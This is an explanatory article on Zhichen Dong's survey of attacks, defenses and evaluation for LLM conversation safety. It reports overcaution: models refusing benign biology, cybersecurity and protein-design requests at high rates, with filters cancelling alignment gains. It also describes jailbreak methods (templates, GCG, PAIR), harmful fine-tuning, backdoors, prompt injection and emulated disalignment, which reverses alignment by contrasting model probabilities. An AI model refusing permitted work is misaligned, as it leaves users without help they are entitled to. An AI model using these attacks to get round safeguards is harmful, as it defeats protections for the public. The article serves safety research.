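# Zhichen Dong's survey of attacks and defenses for LLM conversation safety, and related research

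## Dong and the survey's classification of attacks and defenses

Zhichen Dong is a machine-learning researcher who works mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou et al., 2024) surveys research on how people get these models to produce harmful text and how developers try to prevent it. Dong and colleagues call the goal "conversation safety", meaning that a chat model's responses should contain no harmful information. Dong and Zhanhui Zhou are joint first authors, and all five authors listed the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as their affiliation. The survey appeared in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

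The bibliography site CSAuthors, on its page *Zhichen Dong*, lists eight entries for 2024 and 2025, covering seven distinct works. Two of them, both from the 2024 ICLR conference, apply machine learning to mixed-integer programming, which deals with optimization problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. They address two steps of solving such problems, simplifying the problem beforehand and choosing which variable to split it on. The other five works are about language models. The latest, *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025), lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba as affiliations. The ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, adds two from 2026 on its page *Zhichen Dong*, one about choosing prompts and one about generating text faster. All of these papers are coauthored, so a reader cannot separate Dong's opinions from those of the coauthors.

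### How developers build a chat model

Developers first pre-train a model by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The resulting model is good at continuing text of any kind, including harmful text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. It is called safety alignment when the purpose is to make the model refuse harmful requests and still help with safe ones. Llama-2-chat, for example, is the fine-tuned version of the pre-trained model Llama-2.

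Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 is closed, so OpenAI keeps the weights and customers send requests to the model over the internet. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model remotely. Which attacks are possible depends on who holds the weights and who may change them.

### The attack tree

Dong and colleagues divide attacks by whether the attacker changes the prompt or the weights, and then subdivide each side:

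- Inference-time attacks, which change only the prompt
  - Red-team prompts: harmful requests in plain form, of the sort a user might type
    - written by people, often crowdworkers
    - written by another language model
  - Template-based attacks: a reusable wrapper that fits around any harmful request
    - heuristic, where a person designs the wrapper
    - optimized, where an algorithm searches for it
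      - at token level, producing strings that need not make sense
      - at expression level, producing ordinary sentences
  - Neural prompt-to-prompt attacks: a second model rewrites each request individually
- Training-time attacks, which change the weights
  - fine-tuning on harmful data
  - backdoors, which leave a model well behaved until a hidden trigger appears in the prompt

Notation from a later survey, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), makes the branches easier to tell apart. They write a jailbreak as a transformation T that turns a harmful request P into a new prompt T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response, M(T(P)), fulfills the intent of P. A red-team prompt is P with no transformation. A template-based attack uses the same T for every request, while a neural prompt-to-prompt attack adapts T to each one. Training-time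 attacks replace M with a tampered model. The branches can therefore be combined freely, and Dong and colleagues draw them as a single pipeline in which any prompt, transformed or not, can go to either an intact or a tampered model.

Plain red-team prompts succeed against models without safety alignment but mostly fail against aligned ones, so attackers turned to templates. Some hand-made templates openly pressure the model to put obedience ahead of its safety rules. Others put the request in a form in which the model follows instructions well but has had little safety training, such as an unusual encoding, a less common language or a piece of fiction.

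Attackers usually optimize token-level templates to raise the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing. The search is difficult because text consists of discrete tokens, which an algorithm cannot adjust in small steps. Researchers either replace the discrete choice with a smooth approximation or use the model's gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output) to rank candidate substitutions. GCG, a 2023 method, optimizes one string against several models and many requests at once, and the string also works on models whose internals the attacker cannot inspect. Because these nonsense strings are easy to spot, other researchers search for templates in natural language instead.

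A single template may still suit some requests badly, a problem that neural prompt-to-prompt attacks address. In PAIR, a well-known example, an attacking model receives its earlier attempts with their scores and writes an improved version. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that PAIR succeeds in fewer than twenty queries.

Training on a small amount of harmful data can undo safety alignment, even in closed models that offer remote fine-tuning. Inspecting the customer's data is only a partial defense. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on GPT-4 in which every training example looked harmless by itself. After fine-tuning, the model answered encoded harmful requests with encoded harmful content 99% of the time. A model with a backdoor will also appear safe to a tester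 who does not know the trigger.

### Three layers of defense

Dong and colleagues arrange defenses as three concentric layers. Safety alignment is at the center, inference guidance surrounds it, and filters form the outside.

Safety alignment methods differ mainly in the data they need. Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which pair each question with one good answer, and trains the model to make that answer more probable. The demonstrations can cover safety in general or target a known attack, for example by showing safe replies to malicious role-play. Some methods also use harmful answers, training the model to make them less likely or to criticize their errors.

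Preference methods learn from people's rankings of several answers to the same question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a separate reward model to predict the rankings and then train the chat model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler because it learns from the rankings without a reward model. Both typically combine different goals into one fixed score. Multi-objective RLHF keeps the goals separate so that developers can choose how much helpfulness to trade for safety, and MODPO does the same for DPO.

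Some evidence suggests that separating the goals helps. Li and Fung, in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, cite Safe RLHF, a multi-objective method that cut harmful responses on one evaluation set from 53% to 2.45% while helpfulness scores rose. The method required two separate rounds of human judgments and an extra model to train.

Alignment has known weak points. Cui and colleagues cite a study in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to compromise DPO, while compromising the usual form of RLHF took at least 4%. They also cite work suggesting that alignment mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. If so, that would help explain why so many attacks try to get the model to start its response by agreeing.

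Inference guidance steers the model during generation without changing its weights. The usual form is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's message. Developers can use it to stress safety, tell the model to check itself, or give a few examples of safe replies.

RAIN, a 2023 method, works on the choice of tokens instead. In the search phase, it explores what each candidate for the next token might lead to and scores the safety of those continuations. In the backward phase, it combines the scores to adjust the candidates' probabilities. This makes a token that looks harmless but tends to lead to harmful text less likely before that text is generated. The search takes computing time. Xu and colleagues note that defenses without fine-tuning often shift computation from training to inference, where one query may require several passes through a model.

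Filters screen a model's inputs and outputs. The simplest rule uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Optimized nonsense strings have very high perplexity, so the filter blocks prompts above a threshold. Paraphrasing and retokenization (splitting the same text into different tokens) disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and pools the results, because many optimized attacks stop working when a few characters change.

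Model-based filters learn from examples to recognize harmful text. Older ones are small classifiers, while newer ones include services such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation, and language models that developers prompt or fine-tune for this task.

The survey's running example is a request for bomb-making instructions. The request reaches the outermost layer of defenses first. Typed plainly, it passes the perplexity check because it is ordinary English, but a trained classifier will probably flag it. If the classifier misses it, the model receives the request along with the system prompt, and safety alignment should produce a refusal. A method like RAIN, if running, gives low scores to continuations that contain instructions, which makes them less likely. If the model still answers, an output filter can block the answer before the user sees it.

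The perplexity filter can catch an optimized nonsense string added to a request, but if a second model rewrites the request in fluent prose, only the classifiers and alignment are left to stop it. The three layers describe a company's hosted chatbot well, but whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether it has a system prompt or any filters. An attacker who downloads one therefore faces only the innermost layer, alignment, which fine-tuning can remove. Dong and colleagues recognize the danger and call for new methods to secure models that the public can fine-tune, but their diagram does not show how much of the protection disappears.

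### The classification as a literature review

Dong and colleagues ran no experiments. They can show what researchers had proposed by early 2024 and how the proposals relate, but not that three layers of defense work better than one or which layer stops the most attacks. The results they cite come from studies that used different models and tests, a problem they raise when discussing evaluation.

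They also don't state a rule for choosing papers. In a systematic review, they would list the databases they searched, their search terms, and what they excluded. Without that information, a reader should not infer much from a branch's size or absence. For example, the attack tree has no branch for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model is supposed to treat as data, such as an email it has to summarize. Yet the survey describes a filter against this attack.

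Emulated disalignment exposes a different gap in the classification. This attack, which Zhou, Dong and others published in 2024, contrasts the output probabilities of a safety-aligned model with those of its pre-trained version. The survey classifies it as a training-time attack, but the attacker trains nothing, so guarding the fine-tuning process would not stop it. It also does not fit the definition of an inference-time attack, which requires an adversarial prompt. Dong and colleagues grouped it with training-time attacks because it reproduces the effect of harmful fine-tuning in a form that is easier to distribute. That reason is defensible, but it classifies this attack by its effect, while the survey's categories are based on the stage at which an attack takes place.

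Later surveys classified a closely related attack differently. The "weak-to-strong" jailbreak (separate from Dong's *Weak-to-Strong Search*) uses a small safe model and a small unsafe one to shift a larger model's output probabilities. Li and Fung put it under inference-time attacks. Cui and colleagues put it in a group of jailbreaks that do not rely on prompts, which seems the cleanest solution. Emulated disalignment fits such a group even better because, unlike the weak-to-strong attack, it does not need a model that someone has already made unsafe.

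### What later surveys kept and added

Later surveys have mostly kept the split between training and inference. Li and Fung add misuse by criminals and the risks of autonomous agents. Mao and colleagues combine the split with other divisions, such as whether the attacker can see the model's internals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, extend it to the full life cycle, from data collection to commercial use. The extension matters because nearly all the training-time attacks in Dong's survey target fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that poisoning as little as 0.1% of the pre-training data can have effects that persist through extensive fine-tuning.

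Xu and colleagues exclude training-time attacks and assume an attacker who cannot fine-tune the model, because they want to study failures that come from the model's own behavior. They sort prompt attacks into seven types by dominant mechanism, which splits Dong's template branch among several types. GCG goes to a type that exploits probabilities and gradients. Role-play templates count as human-designed strategies, and attacks through ciphers count as exploiting flaws in a particular model. A "template-based" type remains, but it covers only methods that start from complete prompts and mutate them. Dong's neural prompt-to-prompt category is almost unchanged but is renamed "LLM-based."

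Which scheme is better depends on the use. Dong's branch helps a defender see that one wrapper may work for many requests, and so is worth detecting. Sorting by mechanism better shows what to repair. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, also sort by mechanism, with families such as impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. They compiled 1,364 adversarial dialogues in Italian in which the harmful intent emerges over several turns. Xu and colleagues also treat multi-turn attacks as a separate type. Dong's tree has no such branch, and treats multi-turn conversation mainly as a format for test data.

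The defense layers had a more direct influence. Cui and colleagues cite the survey and reuse its account of inference guidance and filters closely, down to many of the same examples. Their agreement is therefore inheritance and should not count as independent support. Xu and colleagues arrived at a finer division by stage of deployment:

| What the defense does | Dong and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
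| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes the weights | Safety alignment | Safety fine-tuning, adversarial training, model merging | Fine-tuning |
| Adds safety instructions | Inference guidance | Inference guidance | System prompt |
| Adjusts the choice of tokens | Inference guidance | Inference guidance | Intra-process |
| Screens the request | Filter | Content filtering | Pre-filter |
| Screens the answer | Filter | Content filtering | Post-filter |

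The boundary between the middle and outer layers is the least settled part of the classification. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) groups system prompts with the detection and perturbation of prompts, since all of these act on the input, and puts methods that work on token probabilities in a separate group. Paraphrasing is also hard to place. Dong and colleagues define filters as detecting harmful content, but a paraphraser rewrites every input without detecting anything. Li and Fung, who divide defenses into prevention and detection, count paraphrasing as prevention. They also report that in one study it lowered performance on legitimate prompts by an average of 14%.

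Agents are the largest addition. An agent is a language model with tools, memory and some freedom to act, and Mao and colleagues complain that earlier surveys neglected them. In their example, a user asks an agent to put 20 apples in a shopping cart, and an attacker causes it to add 10 bananas. The exchange contains no harmful text, so a definition of safety based on the content of responses would not cover the attack. Mao and colleagues also cite tests in which browser agents carried out malicious instructions, even though language models may refuse harmful requests in conversation. By July 2026 there were surveys specifically on the safety of agent systems, including *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026). Dong and colleagues had said that their survey was limited to conversation, and that limit now excludes much more than it did in 2024.

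## The survey on evaluation, and later measurements of its three open problems

Dong and colleagues describe a safety test as a pipeline. A tester takes harmful requests from a red-team dataset, may alter them with a jailbreak, and sends them to a model with its defenses in place. A person or a program then judges each answer. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an answer judged harmful. This rate depends on every part of the pipeline, so a different dataset or judge can change it even when the model stays the same.

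### The datasets

The survey's table lists 13 public datasets from 2020 to 2023. By the survey's count, they range in size from 817 questions (TruthfulQA) to 137,405 statements (ToxiGen). Twelve cover toxicity, a broad label that includes offensive language, hacking and crime. Five cover discrimination, three cover misinformation and two cover privacy. Only HH-RedTeam, which people wrote by hand, covers all four topics.

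A dataset's format limits what a tester can learn from it. Some datasets contain harmful statements for the model to continue, and others contain questions, either alone or paired with a harmful target answer. Four datasets offer several ranked answers, which suits multiple-choice tests, and three contain multi-turn conversations. A model can pick the safe option in a multiple-choice test and still write something harmful when a user asks an open question.

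Eleven of the datasets are in English only, while SafetyBench and LatentJailbreak also include Chinese. The lack of other languages is a serious gap. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o graded answers from a version of Llama 3 in ten languages. It marked 9 of 314 English answers and 129 of 311 Swahili answers as unsafe.

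The table also has no category for safe requests that look dangerous. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on most of these datasets.

### From answer to verdict

People can read the answers or compare them with reference answers, but this is slow. The simplest automatic method searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Testers can also ask a language model for a yes-or-no verdict, or use a classifier trained to recognize toxic text.

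Phrase matching can overcount or undercount refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts to each of six models in August 2026. Phrase matching gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but two model judges agreed on a refusal for only 20.9% of responses, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Anthropic's Opus 5 refuses in a conversational tone, so phrase matching found a refusal rate of 7.0%, while the judges found 11.5%.

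Better judges still make mistakes, and a judge's accuracy alone doesn't show whether its reported success rate is too high or too low. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to harmful requests, and careful human readers find 30 of them harmful. Judge A catches 28 of the 30 but also flags 16 harmless answers, so it reports a success rate of 44%. Judge B catches only 14 of the harmful answers and flags 2 harmless ones, so it reports 16%. Both judges are right about 82 of the 100 answers.

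Dong and colleagues also describe finer metrics. Testers can measure an attack's robustness by changing a few words and checking whether it still works. They can look for false positives, meaning harmful output that does not follow the request, by measuring how many words the output shares with a reference answer. This check is crude because two answers can give the same instructions in different words. Efficiency also matters because some attacks take far longer to run than others, but Dong and colleagues found no standard way to measure it.

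The survey ends with three open problems: attacks are too alike, models refuse safe requests, and researchers have no common standard for evaluation. Only the second problem has clearly eased since 2024, and mostly for everyday requests.

### Attacks that patches can stop

Dong and colleagues argue that attacks lack variety. Templates have fixed patterns and optimization methods follow known procedures, so developers can make an attack ineffective by training a model on examples of it. This works against old attacks, but it doesn't show that developers can stop new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to 12 well-known defenses broke them fully or substantially, with success rates above 90% in most cases where the original papers had reported rates near zero. Researchers often test defenses on a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, which are the attacks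 this kind of training handles best, so the lack of variety is at least as much a problem with the tests as with the attacks.

For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic trained filters on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what content to allow. The filters stopped many jailbreaks that were not in their training data. They also raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

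Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that such filters could miss a harmful exchange if the prompt and the answer each looked innocent in isolation. Their new classifier reads the two together. To save computing, the final version starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the chat model's internal activations. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The researchers, all at Anthropic, compared four designs:

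| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

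A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The reduction in computation is large and convincing. The robustness ranking is less certain, because the last row is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and the second row on two in 226,000. Cunningham and colleagues also stress that refusals fell from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But their table lists a rate of 0.073% for the older design, so most of that fall must come from something other than the new architecture, such as different thresholds or traffic.

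All the target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Paid red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that such a jailbreak is hard to find, though failed attempts can't prove that none exists. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

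Later in 2026, in the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic described breaking the models' cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but possible. By November, the company had decided that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers.

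Filters therefore need to be more reliable for more capable models. A filter that fails once in a hundred thousand attempts may be acceptable if the worst answer is something a determined person could find in a library, but may be unacceptable if the model can do serious damage. Attack success rates don't reflect this difference because they count harmful answers without measuring how much harm each could do.

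### Refusals of safe requests

The survey attributes false refusal to excessive alignment and inaccurate filters. Researchers measure it with safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The early benchmark XSTest has 250 such prompts, written by hand, and OR-Bench has 80,000. In OR-Bench's tests of 32 models, the safer models tended to refuse more safe requests.

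Models have improved greatly on the older tests. Jordan counted a refusal only when both judges agreed, and recorded prompts blocked by a company's filter separately. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused in three sets that their creators labeled safe. Only Opus 5 had a substantial share of prompts blocked by a filter, shown in the last row.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
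| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Opus 5, blocked by filter | 1.2 | 17.4 | 13.0 |

XSTest is nearly solved. The other two sets still show differences between models, but they are adversarial collections, so their refusal rates don't measure how often ordinary users are refused.

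The last row matters most for the survey's diagnosis. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter accounts for nearly three quarters of Opus 5's refusals. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports over-refusal rates on benign requests "among the lowest" of any recent model, and the model's own refusals in the table are consistent with this. But the filter's blocks raise its rate on OR-Bench-Hard from 6.2% to 23.6%, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A stricter filter can therefore cancel the reduction in false refusals that better alignment brings.

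Fable 5 is a more extreme case. Its system card reports very low over-refusal in the areas of usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, however, can trigger classifiers that hand the conversation to an older model, Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involve no such handover. Yet the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. In another test, which used long tasks for agents, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.

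These figures are compatible, since most people rarely ask about biology or cybersecurity. An average over all traffic will look excellent even if the model is almost useless to a biologist. The 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers has the same limitation, and it is not a false-refusal rate because it counts correct refusals as well as mistaken ones.

Companies differ most clearly in biology. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. One version targets an ordinary human protein, another a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third a protein from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. In May 2026, they gave all 141 prompts to 19 models five times. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A third of the prompts were benign, so the model with the highest rate must have refused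 at least 83% of the benign ones.

Weidener and colleagues scored each model on how well its refusals separated risky prompts from benign ones, and the models that refused most often did not score best. Grok 4.20 had the highest score but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, with no improvement in catching the riskiest prompts. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and say they had encountered such refusals in their own work. They also based their risk levels on official lists of organisms and toxins, which are a rough guide to whether a particular answer would help anyone do harm.

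In some areas, developers still face a trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones. In tests of coding agents on cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Developers can soften the trade-off by having models offer something between a refusal and full help. OpenAI took this approach in 2025 with what it calls "safe completions", which aim to be as helpful as safety allows. Benchmarks that record only refusal or compliance cannot grade such answers properly. Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 frontier models gave hedged, partial help on the riskiest prompts, and whether that is a success or a failure depends on what the answer contained.

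### Success rates that do not compare

Dong and colleagues' third complaint was that researchers measure attack success rates with different model versions and evaluation prompts. Shared benchmarks now exist, including AILuminate and a jailbreak benchmark, both from the industry consortium MLCommons. A shared set of prompts removes one source of variation, but studies can still differ in how many attempts count as one attack and who judges the answers.

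Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the measurements are valid. Valid measurement requires prompts that are really harmful and a judge that applies the intended definition of harm.

Published comparisons often fail the first condition. In one example, a newer method scored 89% and GCG, the attack that optimizes a nonsense string, scored 31%. The newer method could choose the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got only one. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Repeated sampling alone can therefore produce a high success rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request from a Llama 2 chat model, 83% of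 the requests produced at least one answer that their judge classified as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

Some of the prompts labeled harmful are also harmless. One set of 160 prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something that broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine. A model that answers such prompts gets a worse safety score even though answering them is sensible.

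Judges introduce a further bias, which a short formula describes. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is

tα + f(1 − α).

In the invented example above, α is 0.30 and Judge A has t = 28/30 and f = 16/70, which gives 0.28 + 0.16 = 0.44. A judge may make errors more often for some models than for others, which makes the errors matter more. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge has t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on one system, and t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%, and a reader would conclude that the second system was safer.

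Real judges disagree by at least as much. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recently released judges differed by about 30% on the success rate of the same attacks against two models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harm such as violence.

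*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal, gives the harshest assessment. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels of answers from four open-weight models under attack, and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. On one balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, a widely used judge correctly judged 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's.

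The title overstates the result, though. The researchers labeled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, because labeling the many plain refusals would have used up their budget. Their sample therefore leaves out most of the easy cases, and a judge that does no better than chance on it could still do well on all of a model's answers. The finding is still damaging for attack research, which counts flagged answers as successes. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 labeled answers harmful. Attacks that generate many answers per request benefit most from the judge's mistakes, because each answer is another chance for one. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

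Judges can also agree closely. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same 3,150 answers, except for 8 that GPT-4o failed to process. They rated 13.3% and 15.2% unsafe, respectively. Similar totals can hide disagreement about individual answers, but a gap of two percentage points is far below the 30% in *MultiBreak*. A judge's reliability seems to depend heavily on the attack and the model under test, so one validation study cannot show that a judge is reliable in every setting.

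Some researchers now report results from several judges, as *ShallowDefend* (2026) does because its judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated. This shows where judges disagree but not which one is right, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack, and correcting the success rates where the errors differ. That requires human labels for each new combination, an expense that automatic judges were meant to avoid.

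## Derivation and experiment: "Emulated Disalignment" and "Weak-to-Strong Search"

Dong's other two alignment papers from 2024 each derive a method mathematically and then test it. Both methods score a piece of text by the difference between the probabilities that a tuned model and its untuned version assign to it. "Emulated Disalignment" lowers this score to make models harmful, while "Weak-to-Strong Search" raises it to make them more useful.

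### The log-probability difference as a reward

Preference tuning has two competing aims. The model should give responses that earn a high reward, but it should also stay close to the model it started from. Researchers write this as maximizing

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the untuned model. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' probabilities are apart, and β sets how much that distance counts. Some algebra turns the expression into

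β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*), with π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when two models match, so the best possible model is π\*. It starts from the untuned model's probabilities and shifts them toward high-reward responses. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β [log π\*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

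The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The log-probability difference in the brackets is therefore enough to rank them.

Suppose the tuned model gives one response a probability of 0.04 and the untuned model gives it 0.01. Its score is log(0.04/0.01), or +1.39. A second response has a probability of 0.01 under the tuned model and 0.03 under the untuned one, so it scores −1.10. The second response was three times as likely as the first before tuning, but only a quarter as likely afterward. Since a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, its score is also the sum of a score for each token.

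The formula is exact only if tuning produced the best possible model, which real tuning never quite does. Some chat models did not learn from a reward at all, such as Vicuna, which learned to imitate ChatGPT. The formula still assigns a reward to such a pair of models, but only an experiment can show whether that reward has much to do with safety.

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) checked this on four pairs of models, using harmful requests with human-ranked responses. Safe responses tended to score higher than harmful ones in all four. The plots cover only the lowest 15% of scores, so they show that harmful responses get the heaviest penalties, but not how often the reward ranks an ordinary pair of responses correctly.

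### Reversing safety alignment

*Emulated Disalignment* won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2024. Zhanhui Zhou was the lead author, and Dong and Jie Liu are listed after him as equal contributors.

If the difference rewards safety, training a model to minimize it should make the model harmful. Such training would be expensive, but the derivation makes it unnecessary. The formula for the best model holds for any reward, including the negative of this one, so the harmful model's probabilities can be calculated from those of two existing models. An attacker can therefore imitate the result of the training while generating text, without changing any weights. The formula is exact for whole responses, but models write one token at a time, and applying it to each token is an approximation.

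Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on four families of open-weight models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from three datasets, each split into harmful and harmless requests, and two automatic judges rated the responses. Of the 48 resulting combinations, the attack had the highest rate of harmful responses in 43. The other five all involved harmful requests rated by OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates the response without the request.

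The table shows the average percentage of responses judged harmful. In the first column, the pre-trained model is given only an instruction to misbehave. The middle column uses the same kind of contrast as the attack, but replaces the aligned model with the pre-trained model given a harmless instruction.

| Family | Pre-trained model | Contrast without the aligned model | Emulated disalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
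| Llama-1 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama-2 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

The abstract says that the attack "doubles the harmfulness" of pre-trained models, which is true only of Alpaca. The other three increases are between 64% and 76%. The middle column also shows that the aligned model accounts for only 5.6 to 10.1 percentage points of the increase, which is most of it for Mistral but a third of it for Alpaca.

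The averages combine harmful and harmless requests, but the rates rose much more on the harmless ones. On harmful requests, they rose by between a third and a half. On harmless requests, they rose to between 2.7 and 4.6 times their earlier level, because the reversed model tends to begin with something harmful and then continue in the same vein. Someone looking for help with a crime cares about the smaller increase, on harmful requests.

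In a controlled test, Zhou and colleagues examined whether safer models become more harmful when reversed. They aligned one base model at seven strengths, reversed each version, and also trained models directly to be harmful. Over most of the range, stronger alignment led to a more harmful reversal, and the reversed models were more harmful than the directly trained ones. At the strongest alignment, however, the reversed models gave short responses with little room for harm, and were much less harmful than the directly trained ones. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the token-by-token approximation fails there. The claim that safety alignment backfires is therefore well supported for moderate alignment, but it doesn't hold in general.

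### The case against open release

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the community should reconsider the open release of language models, even safety-aligned ones. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because the attack needs the full output probabilities of both models and a shared vocabulary. In practice, that usually means two open-weight models from one family, though the attack also worked across Llama-1, Llama-2 and Alpaca, which have the same vocabulary. Anyone who meets these conditions already has the pre-trained model, which answers many harmful requests without an attack.

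Withholding the aligned model would therefore remove only what that model adds to the attack. Withholding the pre-trained model would block this attack, but people could still fine-tune the aligned one. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench* and could make every one harmful while preserving most of its abilities. Five of the models had extra defenses against tampering, which largely failed. Emulated disalignment is one of several ways around alignment, and not an especially important one for someone who can fine-tune.

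The stronger argument against open release is that safeguards don't last. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that developers often report that their defenses resist harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defenses, the best last for only several hundred training steps. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise describes safeguards inside the model as promising but "early-stage and technically demanding".

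The most durable safeguard so far is filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, more than ten times as many as models with existing safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

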